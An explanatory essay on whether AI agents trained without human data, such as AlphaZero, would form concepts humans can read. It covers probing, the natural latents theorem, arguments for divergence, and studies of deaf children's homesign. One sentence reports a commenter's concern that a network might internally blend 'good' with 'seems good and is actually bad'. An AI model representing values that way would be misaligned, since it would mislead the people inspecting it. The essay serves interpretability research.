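# Would agents trained without human data form concepts humans can read?

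## What would it mean for a self-taught system's concepts to be readable?

Most of today's AI systems learn from things that people made. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, trains first on an enormous body of human text, so we would expect at least some of what is inside it to correspond to the ideas people write about. A self-taught system learns by trial and error without human data, and the distinctions it draws may or may not be ones that people would recognise. This matters for inspecting such a system, because inspectors have to describe what is inside it in human terms.

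The standard example of a self-taught system is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. David Silver led the research, as he had for the earlier AlphaGo, which trained first on the games of human experts and went on to beat the world champion at the board game Go. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go "from nothing but the rules". Within hours of starting, it was outplaying Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional chess programs.

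Grandmasters who studied its games easily described them in terms of exposed kings, active pieces and long-term sacrifices. But such commentary describes the moves, and the program could choose a move that a person would explain by king safety without representing king safety at all. To find out whether it has the concept, researchers have to examine its internal computation.

### Where a concept would be

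AlphaZero learns by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, compares reinforcement learning to conditioning in psychology, where the learner repeats actions that lead to reward and drops those that don't. In Kahn's definition, the person training the model sets the reward. For AlphaZero, the reward is the result of the game.

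The games come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides. The program uses a neural network, which consists of many simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths start out random. Given a position, the network produces a first guess at the good moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses both to look ahead through possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusts the connections to bring the first guess closer to what the search chose and the estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network then plays more games, and the cycle repeats millions of times.

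The network represents each position it receives as a pattern of activity in its units. The pattern consists of many numbers, none of them labeled.

A concept here is a reusable distinction that a learner draws and that helps it predict or act. A chess program has a good claim to a concept of an exposed king if it responds in a similar way to thousands of positions that have an exposed king but otherwise look very different. Memorising that one particular position is lost doesn't count as having a concept, because the program can't reuse that fact in other positions.

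Researchers usually look for concepts in a network's representation with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen concept from the network's activity. They collect many positions, label each by whether the concept applies, and record the network's activity on it. They then fit the probe to some of the positions and test it on the rest. The method can find only concepts that researchers choose in advance. The labels are also human, but they are added after the network has been trained, so they don't affect what it learned.

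### Four tests

"Readable" can mean at least four things, and one chess concept, the bishop pair, is enough to distinguish them. White has the bishop pair when White still has both bishops and Black does not. A bishop moves diagonally, so it stays on squares of one colour for the whole game. Two bishops together cover both colours, and players commonly value the advantage at about half a pawn.

The bishop pair is decodable if a probe can predict from the network's representation whether White has it. Decodability is the easiest test to pass and the least informative. AlphaZero's input already marks the square of every bishop, so a probe only has to count them, and it might well succeed on an untrained network with random connections. A careful researcher therefore runs the same probe on the raw board and on an untrained network, and counts only the trained network's improvement over them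 as evidence of learning.

A concept is nameable if people already have a word or a short description for it. This test measures human vocabulary, so its result can change even when the network does not. The bishop pair passes now, but it would have failed before players began to speak of the two bishops as a pair.

A concept is teachable if a person or another network can learn it from examples and then apply it to new cases. Any club player can learn the bishop pair this way in a few minutes. Suppose the network detects something narrower, a condition in the pawn structure under which two bishops will matter twenty moves later. The condition has no name, and no chess book describes it. If strong players study enough positions with and without it and can then sort new ones correctly, the concept is teachable and can be given a name. If only a second network can learn it, the concept is regular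 enough to pass on but of little use to a human inspector.

The last test is whether the network causally uses the concept. Researchers alter the activity inside the network, pushing it towards the pattern that normally goes with having the bishop pair. They leave the board alone, because taking a bishop off would change much else about the position. If the network's estimate of its chance of winning rises, or its preferred move changes, the network uses the concept. If nothing happens, the probe has found a by-product that is present in the activity but that no later step depends on.

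So the bishop pair could be decodable, nameable and teachable even if the network makes no use of it. By contrast, the network might rely on the unnamed pawn condition in every game. That condition might even be decodable in principle, but nobody could train the probe because nobody would know how to label the positions.

An alien concept is one that a system uses and that people neither have nor can readily learn. Lacking a name is not enough to make a concept alien, since people often learn things that have no name. "Readily" is imprecise, and a distinction that a world champion learns after a month of study but most people never learn is a borderline case that no definition will settle. To be readable for the purpose of inspection, a concept must causally affect what the system does, and people must have a name for it or be able to learn it. Decoding a concept from a system does not show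 that the system uses it, so the many human chess concepts that researchers found by probing AlphaZero do not by themselves meet this standard.

### What "no human data" takes away

Human data means text, recorded games, labels or demonstrations made by people and used to train a system. AlphaZero used none of these, but people still shaped it in other ways, and any explanation of its concepts has to take that influence into account.

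People invented chess, including the bishop, its diagonal move, and the rule that the game ends when a king cannot escape. DeepMind's engineers chose chess as the task and set the reward. They presented each position to the network with a separate layer of input for each type of piece, so the category "bishop" was built into the input. They also chose a network design that combines information from neighbouring squares first.

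None of this specifies that the bishop pair is valuable or that an exposed king is dangerous. Those ideas follow from the rules and the goal, and AlphaZero could acquire them only through training. Some are closer to the input than others. Recognizing the bishop pair takes one step of counting, while judging a king's safety depends on many pieces at once and on what they might do next. The further a concept is from what the designers supplied, the more we can learn about self-taught learners in general from finding it in the network.

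Effects of a system's design can easily be mistaken for effects of training without human data. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 on the Elo scale of playing strength once DeepMind removed the human games and relied on self-play alone. DeepMind had also redesigned the network between those versions, so removing the human games can't explain the whole gain.

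The same accounting helps with cases outside board games. Some deaf children who grow up among hearing people, without access to a sign language, invent a gesture system called homesign to communicate with them. Some people have no usable language in early childhood, a condition known as language deprivation. In experiments on emergent communication, artificial agents develop their own signals because a shared task rewards them for doing so. In each case, the learners lack something that ordinary learners get from other people, but much else remains in place.

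| Case | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf children who invent homesign | Speech they can hear; a sign language they can see | A human brain and body; family life; the gestures of hearing people |
| Adults who grew up without language | Usable language in early childhood, often for much longer | A human brain; the everyday physical world; in many cases ordinary company |
| Artificial agents that communicate | Human words and examples of their use | A task, a reward and a signalling channel that people designed; sometimes image-processing parts trained on human labels |
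| Self-play systems | Recorded games, labels and demonstrations | Rules, reward, network design and search procedure |

The first two rows differ from the last two in the learner as well as the data. A child invents signs with a human brain in a human household, and an artificial agent has neither. If children's invented signs turn out to be easy for other people to read, that is only weak evidence that a machine's would be.

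### Why the question is practical now

For years this question was about game-playing programs, and the answer had little practical importance. In 2025 Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published an essay called "The Era of Experience", written as a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. The blog aicounsel, in *"Era of Experience" (MIT) by Grok*, summarises the proposal as a shift from human-generated data to agents that learn primarily from interacting with their environments, which is supposed to take them beyond what people have recorded. The blog rejects the argument on the ground that human data is inexhaustible, since people create more of it every waking moment. In a post by the chip maker NVIDIA, Silver says that building systems that know what humans already know is the easier problem of AI, and that the harder one is building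 "systems that discover new knowledge for themselves". More human data of the same sort would not obviously help with that, so the blog's point about quantity does not address Silver's complaint.

Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company on this idea, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Its stated mission is to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, and it plans to do so through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, in what Kahn reports was the largest seed round ever in Europe. The British Business Bank, which the UK government owns, contributed $20 million of that.

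It is less clear how far the company intends to avoid human data. Its page on the site of Sequoia, a venture capital firm that co-led the round, and its entry in EQT's *Current Portfolio* carry the same mission text, so the company probably wrote it. The text promises a "superlearner" that can discover knowledge and skills endlessly, "without relying on human data". Read strictly, that describes what the finished system will be able to do, and it does not quite rule out using human data at some stage of building it.

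Other accounts of the plan are stricter or looser about human data. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, promise "No pre-training. No imitation." and "no human data to shortcut the system". *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, a UK government press release of April 2026, describes systems that learn from experience instead of being "trained only on vast amounts of existing data". The word "only" means that this version would still allow a great deal of human data. The firmest promise therefore comes from investors, who have good reason to make the plan sound bold.

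Silver's record also leaves the question open. Of the four systems that Huang and Lin present as one lineage (AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and AlphaProof), only AlphaZero learned without human data. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, started from recorded human matches, and AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, built on a language model.

There is no system to examine yet. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecast from summer 2026, found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations from the company. Its median date for a first public result was February 2028, and it rated games or simulated environments the most likely subject, at 33 per cent. Until a result appears, AlphaZero and its relatives are the closest systems available to study.

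Even on the strictest reading of the plan, people will still choose what the system learns from. Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", and somebody has to build that world. In November 2026, Fast AI Jobs listed a vacancy at the company for a *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. Huang and Lin also hope for materials, medicines and computers that "we don't yet have the vocabulary to describe". Such products would fail the test of having a name, but whether people could still learn the ideas behind them may depend on the simulated worlds. If those worlds resemble the one people live in, the system will encounter many of the regularities that human concepts track, though it may not group them as people do.

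## Why might separate learners reach the same concepts, and why might they not?

If the way a learner groups the regularities it encounters depends mainly on the world, two learners that share only their surroundings should still form concepts that translate into each other. A shared world guarantees very little if the grouping depends mainly on the learner. A theorem now supports the view that the world matters more, and its assumptions are a good guide to where we should expect learners to agree.

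### The case for convergence

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, calls the optimistic view the natural abstraction hypothesis. It makes three claims. First, most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to things far away, so a short summary is enough to predict the system's effects on them. Second, many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries. Third, people use these same summaries in everyday thought. For instance, anyone predicting what a gear will do to the rest of a machine needs to know its angle but can ignore its atoms.

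Word learning provides one of the better arguments that separate learners reach the same concepts. *Natural Latents the Concepts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how many examples a child should need to learn a word such as "dog". A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting them into dogs and everything else. A child would need about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples to identify an arbitrary rule, but children manage with between one and five. They must therefore have a short list of candidate meanings before they hear the word. The adults around them must have much the same list, since they have seen different dogs and still mean the same thing by the word. But these children and adults all have human brains, so the argument doesn't show whether the list comes from the world or from the brain.

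*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that engineers can graft parts of one trained network onto another, or merge two networks, and get something that works. That would be surprising if every network encoded the world in its own way. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because engineers usually merge networks that began as copies of the same original.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks grow larger and more capable, their representations approach a single statistical model of the reality behind the data, whatever kind of data they train on. Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then checked whether the two kinds of network placed the same items close together. Better language models matched the vision models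 more closely. The match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real difference. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, later translated between the representations of different text models without matched examples, which would be hard if the models had little structure in common.

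All these networks learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, usually of things they have names for. The networks might have similar concepts because their data come from the same world, or because people selected and described what is in the data. Only the first explanation could apply to a system trained without human data.

### What would guarantee agreement

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell start from this point and ask what it would take for the internal structures to match anyway. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the same observations. Each explains the observations with a latent, a quantity that a learner infers rather than observes directly. Examples are the bias of a coin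 and, if you can see only the molecules, the temperature of a gas.

Now divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the latent, the parts are independent. Once you know its value, seeing X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent's value.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container at equilibrium. You can measure it from either chunk, and once you know it, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in the other.

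Suppose that Alice's latent and Bob's latent are both natural over the same two parts. The proof that they carry the same information is short, at least for latents with a list of separate possible values:

1. Fix the value of Alice's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. Pick any value that Bob's latent might have, and let p be its probability now that Alice's is fixed.
3. By redundancy, Bob can work out his latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always match. Each answer has probability p of being the chosen value.
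4. Because the parts are independent, the probability that both answers are the chosen value is p × p. Because the answers always match, it is also just p.
5. So p = p², which is true only of 0 and 1. With Alice's latent fixed, Bob's has exactly one possible value.

Alice's latent therefore determines Bob's. Swap the names and the same steps show that Bob's determines Alice's.

The argument needs only mediation for Alice's latent and only redundancy for Bob's. This form is the useful one for anyone inspecting a machine, because the machine's latent doesn't have to be natural. If the machine's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and a person can recover some human concept from either part alone, then the latent determines that concept's value.

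Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's guarantee holds only if her latent satisfies the redundancy condition, meaning that it can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Bob could use a complete copy of X₁ as his latent. That copy satisfies mediation, because once Bob knows X₁, seeing it again tells him nothing more about X₂. For Alice's latent to be computable from whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be computable from X₁ alone, and by the same reasoning from X₂ alone.

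### A thousand flips of a coin

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* works through a simple case, 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Suppose one learner sees the first 500 flips and another sees the last 500. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because each learner can estimate the bias from its own flips. The typical error in estimating a probability p from 500 flips is √(p(1−p)/500), or about 0.02 for a nearly fair coin. If the coin really lands heads 60 per cent of the time, one learner might count 306 heads and the other 291, giving estimates of 0.61 and 0.58. For most purposes the two learners agree about the coin, even though they saw none of the same flips.

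This fails when there are only three flips and each flip is its own part. A natural latent would have to be recoverable from any one flip, and a flip contains a single bit, so the latent could be little more than the result of that flip. But the other two flips do not reveal that result, and knowing it does not make them independent of each other. So there is no natural latent, or only a very bad approximation to one. The same problem comes up with dogs, since a particular dog may have three legs, and so no one can recover the general properties of dogs from one animal. The post's solution is to use large random groups of dogs as the parts.

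Even with many flips, the agreement is never complete. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, measures the missing information in the similar case of a biased die. If the second observer shared their rolls, the first would have twice as much data, which would halve the variance of the estimate. This would add half a bit of information, however many rolls each observer started with. For the coin, pooling the flips would cut the typical error from 0.022 to 0.016. With 500 million flips each, the missing half bit would affect only the fifth decimal place.

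Learners with separate data can agree more easily on the answers to coarser questions. Wentworth and Lorell suppose two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and ask only which side came up more often in each batch. After seeing one batch, an observer has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Many everyday words mark similarly coarse distinctions, which may be part of why people with very different experience can use them.

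None of this shows that a learner will have natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer intuitions for that but no proof. A natural latent is the smallest summary that keeps everything one part reveals about the other, so it suits a learner with limited memory that does not know what it will have to predict. It is also the largest quantity that can be recovered from each part, so it suits a learner that can't rely on any single input. *Natural Latents the Concepts* acknowledges that the memory argument doesn't explain why people organise their thinking around dogs in general, which remains an open question. A natural latent for dogs would include the typical dog genome, which alone is about 1.2 gigabytes, and nobody holds that in their head.

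### The case for divergence

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that evidence alone doesn't determine which concepts to use. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "Bleen" is the reverse, with blue before the date and green after. Green seems simpler to us because we can define it without mentioning a date, but a creature that grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", and would find our word more complicated.

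Whether the theorem rules out such a creature depends on what the creature expects. If it expects emeralds dug up in 2101 to be blue, its predictions differ from ours, and the theorem covers only learners who make the same predictions. If it expects them to be green, as we do, it will call them bleen. Its concepts, together with the date, then carry exactly the same information as ours, so the two sets are equivalent under the theorem.

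The guarantee is weaker than it first looks because Wentworth and Lorell count two latents as the same if each can be computed from the other. For a gas, any two of pressure, temperature and density will do, because the third can be computed from them. That is harmless, but an encrypted file and its key also carry the same information as the plain file. A network may likewise contain a concept in a form too complicated for a probe to decode. One commenter on *Natural Latents the Concepts* raises a related safety concern. "Good" may be a natural latent, but so may "seems good and is actually bad", and a network could store a mixture of the two that an inspector would have to separate.

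Another commenter objects that there are far too many natural latents for any learner to have them all. Dogs in general have one, and so do grey dogs with three legs. Something must determine which ones a learner picks up, and the obvious candidates are facts about the learner. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website about existential risk, starts by arguing that many ways of dividing up reality would work, and that people chose theirs to suit human needs and brains. It gives two further reasons to expect strange concepts in AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Better concepts than ours may exist for a given task, and a system that learns to do the task well may find them. The world may also be very unlike our picture of it, so that a system moves away from our concepts as it gets closer to the truth.

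The essay applies this more to some concepts than to others, and its distinctions seem right. For perceptual concepts such as chairs and dogs, there may be no better way to tell what belongs than by the features people already use. In physics, however, people have replaced their concepts of matter and motion several times since the ancient Greeks, while keeping roughly the same concept of a dog. The essay treats games as a separate category. Nobody would think of a pawn without first having chess, so the world alone gives a learner no reason to form the concept.

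Existing neural networks provide some evidence of divergence. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviewed research on image classifiers and concluded that they probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Researchers can reuse parts of a network trained on one set of images for quite different images, so the network must have learned something more general than quirks of its training set. Yet noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. On one interpretation, which Freiesleben takes from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, the noise disturbs fine textures that help to identify animals but that people ignore. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

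These classifiers learned from human labels, but the labels determined only which animals to separate, not how to separate them. Even training on human data therefore did not guarantee human concepts. However, sorting still photographs is a narrow task. The panda's shape would probably be more useful to a network that had to predict where the panda would go next.

A sufficiently strong learner might have no separate concepts at all. People think of a forest as trees largely because they can't keep track of its particles. A learner with enough memory and computing power could track them, and no step of its calculation would need a quantity for "tree". A less powerful learner could know that most blue objects are egg-shaped, most red ones are cubes and furry ones tend to be soft, and combine thousands of such tendencies in each prediction without ever sorting the objects into kinds. Both learners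 resemble Bob with his complete copy of X₁. Someone with access to their internals could in principle compute whether there is a tree, but would find no part to alter that represented only trees.

### Ideas natural to a culture, and ideas natural to a brain

People may find an idea strange because of what they have been taught or because of what their brains can do. An idea is natural to a culture if people raised in that culture learn the idea easily from those around them. It is natural to an architecture (the design of a brain or network) if learners built that way pick it up easily whatever their upbringing.

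The number line is an example of a concept shaped by culture. Adults who went to school generally space numbers evenly along a line. Among the Mundurukú of the Amazon, many of whom have had little schooling, adults tend to space small numbers farther apart than large ones. Both groups have the same kind of brain, so the difference must come from experience. Snow is a simpler case. People who have never encountered it may have no concept of it, but they would form one within minutes of seeing it.

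Architecture's effect on the concepts a learner forms is easiest to see in machines. An image network trained to separate red rectangles from blue circles will usually go by colour, because the input already contains each pixel's colour, while shape takes several steps to compute. If the network received the same drawings as lists of geometric figures, it might well go by shape.

The distinction matters because people can still learn an idea that is foreign only to their culture. A fully alien concept would have to be foreign to the human brain. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside because many ideas depend on a long chain of others. A physicist who brought a box of electronics to the year 500 would have struggled to explain it because the audience lacked the background knowledge, even though their brains were capable of learning it. If people fail to learn a machine's concept,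 we can't conclude that it is alien until they have had a fair chance to learn the ideas it builds on.

### Agents with different senses or rewards

Wentworth and Lorell's learners agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into parts. Real agents may not agree on either. Differences in senses are less of a problem, because the theorem allows each learner to have some observations that the other lacks. A bat and a person might therefore both have a concept of a wall, even though one hears it and the other sees it. The theorem does not help where the senses have nothing in common. Human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. An instrument that measures every wavelength would distinguish them, and would have no particular reason to group them as we do.

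Even learners with similar senses will disagree somewhat. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of a random bit and its copy, each seen by a different observer. If the copy is perfect, both observers know one shared bit for certain. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a fresh random bit replaces the copy, each observer's bit still carries 0.955 bits of information about the other's, but they no longer share anything for certain. Every combination of the two bits is possible, so the only answers guaranteed to match are ones that ignore the data. Exact natural latents practically never occur outside textbook examples.

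*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, the next post in the same series, applies this to two cameras in opposite corners of a room. Call the part of a concept that one camera cannot supply, and the other could, its remainder. The post proves an equation that holds for any two views:

total remainder = information in the concept − information the views share + agreement the concept leaves unexplained

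When two views are almost identical and their noise follows a bell curve, a concept that explains all their agreement leaves a remainder of half a bit on each side. Leaving a little of the agreement unexplained can reduce both kinds of error to about a fifth of a bit, and no concept can do better. The post correctly concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept, but as with the coin, a fraction of a bit may make no practical difference.

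Disagreement over predictions is a bigger obstacle to shared concepts. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample to the robustness result they had hoped to prove. A channel takes in a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that it reproduces them perfectly, and Bob is almost sure that it outputs only noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2^50, so their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure. But Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he expects the output to be unrelated to the input.

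Fifty bits is a small fraction of a million, but it is as much evidence as 50 fair coin tosses all coming up heads, and in ordinary terms Alice and Bob disagree completely. As one commenter notes, two learners with roughly similar experience may never differ in this way. An agent that had only seen the channel broken might, though. Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to construct latents that stay closer together, with a bound that gets worse as the number of variables grows.

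Rewards don't appear in the theorem, and they can undermine it in two ways. First, an agent goes where the reward is, so rewards affect what it sees and can produce the kind of difference in predictions that the theorem does not allow. Second, rewards affect what an agent needs to predict. A logger and a mushroom gatherer can spend years in the same wood, but only the logger needs to know which trunks are straight. A commenter on *Natural Latents the Concepts* argues that usefulness should be part of the definition. The word "stop" groups together many different sounds, and the grouping is useful because other people respond to it.

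Redundancy can fail too, when a concept is spread across the parts. No single atom in a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog. Larger chunks often do, but in a precisely engineered machine even a large piece might be compatible with several states of the whole. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raised this problem and was told that it was being actively worked on.

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee is therefore conditional. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes two agents' latents as "not mutually alien or incomprehensible" insofar as the latents are approximately natural and the agents agree in their predictions. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth accepts that a network's internal concepts could in principle be totally different from a person's. He doesn't expect them to be, because of what researchers have so far found inside networks, but most of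 that evidence comes from systems that learned from human data.

### What each side predicts

Deaf children who have no language to copy invent their own gestures, called homesign. Both sides expect people to be able to read these gestures, but the gestures can still help test whether concepts come from culture. If children in very different households make the same distinctions, culture can't be the source, though the world or the brain still could be.

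If the convergence view is right, adults who grew up without language should still have most concepts of objects, people and causes, because everyday experience provides the evidence for them. They should lack concepts that exist mainly because a culture passes them on. If words do more than label groupings that people already have, these adults should lack other concepts too.

Artificial agents that invent codes are a sharper test. The memory argument predicts that agents that must describe many varied scenes through a narrow channel will converge on distinctions people recognise, while agents with a wide channel and a simple task have no reason to, because they can send raw detail. Someone who thinks concepts follow goals would expect both groups to develop private codes fitted to whatever earns the reward.

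In self-play, a system learns only from the rules of the game, which human players share. If separate learners converge, AlphaZero should therefore have many of the concepts that chess players have. The theorem supports this prediction less than it might seem to, because a king's safety can't be read from any single piece. AlphaZero also has to predict only good moves and results, which is much less than everything about a position.

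Both sides could be right at different levels of ability. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* borrows a chart from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which a weak system's concepts are confused, those of a system near human ability are clear and familiar, and those of a much stronger system grow steadily more alien. If the chart is right, a program that plays a game far better than any person should have some concepts that no human player has. Strong players should be able to learn most of these from well-chosen examples if Wentworth is right, but if human concepts depend heavily on human brains, even a world champion should be unable to learn some of them.

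## What do deaf children create when no one gives them a language?

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language. Medical professionals often advise hearing parents against signing, although signing has no known negative effects (Flaherty, Hunsicker and Goldin-Meadow, 2021, *Structural biases that children bring to language learning*). If a child's hearing loss is too severe for them to learn speech and nobody at home signs, the child grows up with no language to copy. These children communicate with their families through homesign.

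The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her collaborators have studied homesigners since the 1970s, in the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua. They film the children at home with toys and picture books while relatives talk and gesture to them as usual. Her review, *Discovering the Biases Children Bring to Language Learning* (2020), lists properties of language that recur in the children's gestures and a few that never appear.

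### What homesign has and lacks

Homesigners, deaf children who invent their own gestures, break scenes into pieces rather than acting them out whole, even though hands are well suited to mime. One American boy offered a researcher a snack by jabbing his hand at his mouth, for "eat", and then pointing at the researcher. He later repeated the offer while holding a toy hammer. He pointed at the snack with the hammer, made the "eat" gesture with the hammer still in his hand, and pointed it at the researcher. As mime, the gesture would have shown him eating the hammer, so the jab at the mouth was working as a word.

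Adult homesigners in Nicaragua sometimes depict an event less accurately in order to mark a finer distinction. For two people high-fiving, they bring both hands together in mirror image. Two people punching each other at the same moment look just as symmetrical, but the homesigners sign this as a single punch, often followed by another. The same distinction exists in English, where we can say "John and Mary high-fived" but have to add "each other" to "John and Mary punched".

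The gestures themselves have reusable parts. A hand shaped like an O, with the fingers touching the thumb, means handling something less than two inches wide. Combined with a turning movement, it means rotating such an object. Goldin-Meadow reports that a short list of handshapes and movements covers most of the gestures each child makes and predicts new ones. Homesign is therefore a compositional code, in which the meaning of a message follows from its parts and their arrangement.

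Homesigners also order their gestures consistently. Children in the United States, China and Turkey tend to put the thing acted on before the action. The boy with the snack added the doer at the end, whereas hearing adults asked to describe such events using only their hands put the doer first, whatever language they speak. Goldin-Meadow concludes that children have a bias towards using some fixed order, but that no particular order is built in. Homesigners can also use a group of gestures in place of a single one. An American child asked for a coin by making a small circle for "penny", pointing at the penny, and then pointing at himself. The first two gestures together filled the place that either could have filled alone.

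Even adult homesigners have no device for playing down the doer, as English does in "the door was closed by Charlie". Their vocabulary is also unstable. In *Watching language grow in the manual modality*, Goldin-Meadow, Brentari and colleagues (2015) showed four Nicaraguan homesigners short animations of objects such as books and lollipops. A homesigner often used different handshapes to name the same object on different occasions, while deaf people who signed with one another were more consistent. But the same homesigners systematically changed the handshape in their verbs depending on whether a person moved the object or it moved by itself. It seems that a person can invent a piece of grammar alone but needs a community to settle on a vocabulary.

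Some researchers who have worked with homesigners rate their systems less highly. *Creation through Contact* (Kegl, Senghas and Coppola, 1999) describes Nicaraguan homesign as idiosyncratic, variable even within one person, and lacking most of what we would recognise as syntax.

### Testing for a grammar

Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers interpret the gestures. Goldin-Meadow's coders knew which toys were in the room, and when the researchers filming a child could not understand a gesture, they asked the parents. With this help, coders might see more structure than the gestures have, or mistake a few memorised routines for a grammar.

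*Statistical evidence that a child can create a combinatorial linguistic system* (Goldin-Meadow and Yang, 2017) addresses the worry about routines with a test that Charles Yang had developed for spoken language. In English, any singular noun that can follow "a" can also follow "the". But in a large collection of professional writing, only 25.2 per cent of nouns appear with both, even though the writers certainly have a grammar. Most nouns are rare, so there are few chances for them to appear with both words, and most also occur mainly with one of the two ("the bathroom", but "a bath"). The figure for young children's speech is 20 to 40 per cent, so it doesn't show that the children are repeating phrases they have heard, as some psychologists have thought.

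Yang's test calculates how many nouns should appear with both words if a speaker combines them freely. Suppose a sample has N different items and S mentions in total. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the item ranked r has a probability of

p = 1 / (r × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

If the favoured form takes a share B of the mentions, the chance that the item appears in both forms is

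1 − (1 − Bp)^S − (1 − (1 − B)p)^S + (1 − p)^S

The terms subtract the chance that each form never appears, then add back the chance that neither appears, because it was subtracted twice. The average over all the items is the expected share, which for the professional writing is 26.5 per cent, very close to the actual 25.2 per cent.

Goldin-Meadow and Yang applied this to a deaf American boy they call David, whom researchers had filmed in eleven two-hour sessions between the ages of two and five. David could refer to a bird by pointing at it, like saying "that", or by flapping his hands, like saying "bird". He mentioned 392 different things 2,297 times in these two ways, and the favoured form accounted for 92.4 per cent of the mentions. By the formula, the thing he mentioned most should come up about 350 times and almost certainly in both forms. The hundredth most mentioned should come up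 three or four times, with about a 22 per cent chance of appearing in both forms. The average chance over all 392 things is 19.4 per cent. David used both forms for 88 of them, or 22.4 per cent.

Eleven other comparisons came out similarly. For example, 42 per cent of the things he mentioned were expected to appear in both sentences about actions and sentences about states, and 39 per cent did. Across all twelve comparisons, the agreement between expected and actual figures was 0.975, where 1 means they are identical. The test can also give a negative result. When Yang applied it to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee trained to sign, Nim's combinations were significantly less varied than a grammar would produce.

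This is good evidence that David was not just repeating fixed routines, though it comes from one child and the twelve comparisons reuse the same recordings. It is weaker evidence that the coders identified his categories correctly. They had to decide from context whether flapping hands meant "bird" or "fly", and two coders who agree 94 per cent of the time could still be making the same mistake. A better test would be whether someone who doesn't know what the homesigner is describing can work it out.

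### Strangers who understood better than mothers

Carrigan and Coppola (2017), in *Successful communication does not drive language development*, ran this check with four deaf adults in Nicaragua. None had learned a sign language or much Spanish, and they did not know one another, so each had a separate homesign system. Coppola had filmed them describing short videos of simple events, such as a sheet of paper burning or a man kissing a woman. An earlier analysis found that three of them put the noun most likely to be the subject at the start of the sentence about 90 per cent of the time.

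Each homesigner's mother watched the recorded descriptions, as many times as she liked, and after each one chose the matching picture out of four. The wrong pictures might show another person doing the same thing, the same person doing something else, or the same people with their roles reversed. The mothers, who had lived with their children for at least 20 years, scored 46, 48, 53 and 75 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All four did better when a hearing son or daughter described the same events in Spanish, although for one of them the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

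The mothers often reversed who did what to whom, so they were not using the order of the gestures. They also made mistakes about events with only one person or object. Other relatives did somewhat better, with siblings scoring between 57 and 72 per cent. Relatives who began communicating with the homesigner at a younger age understood more, but the number of years they had done so made no significant difference.

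To check whether the descriptions were unclear, a research assistant with no knowledge of sign languages judged whether each contained enough information to pick out the right picture. Between 50 and 94 per cent did, depending on the homesigner and the kind of event. In one that did not, the homesigner pointed at their own skirt to mean "cloth", which could have been either a handkerchief or a bandanna.

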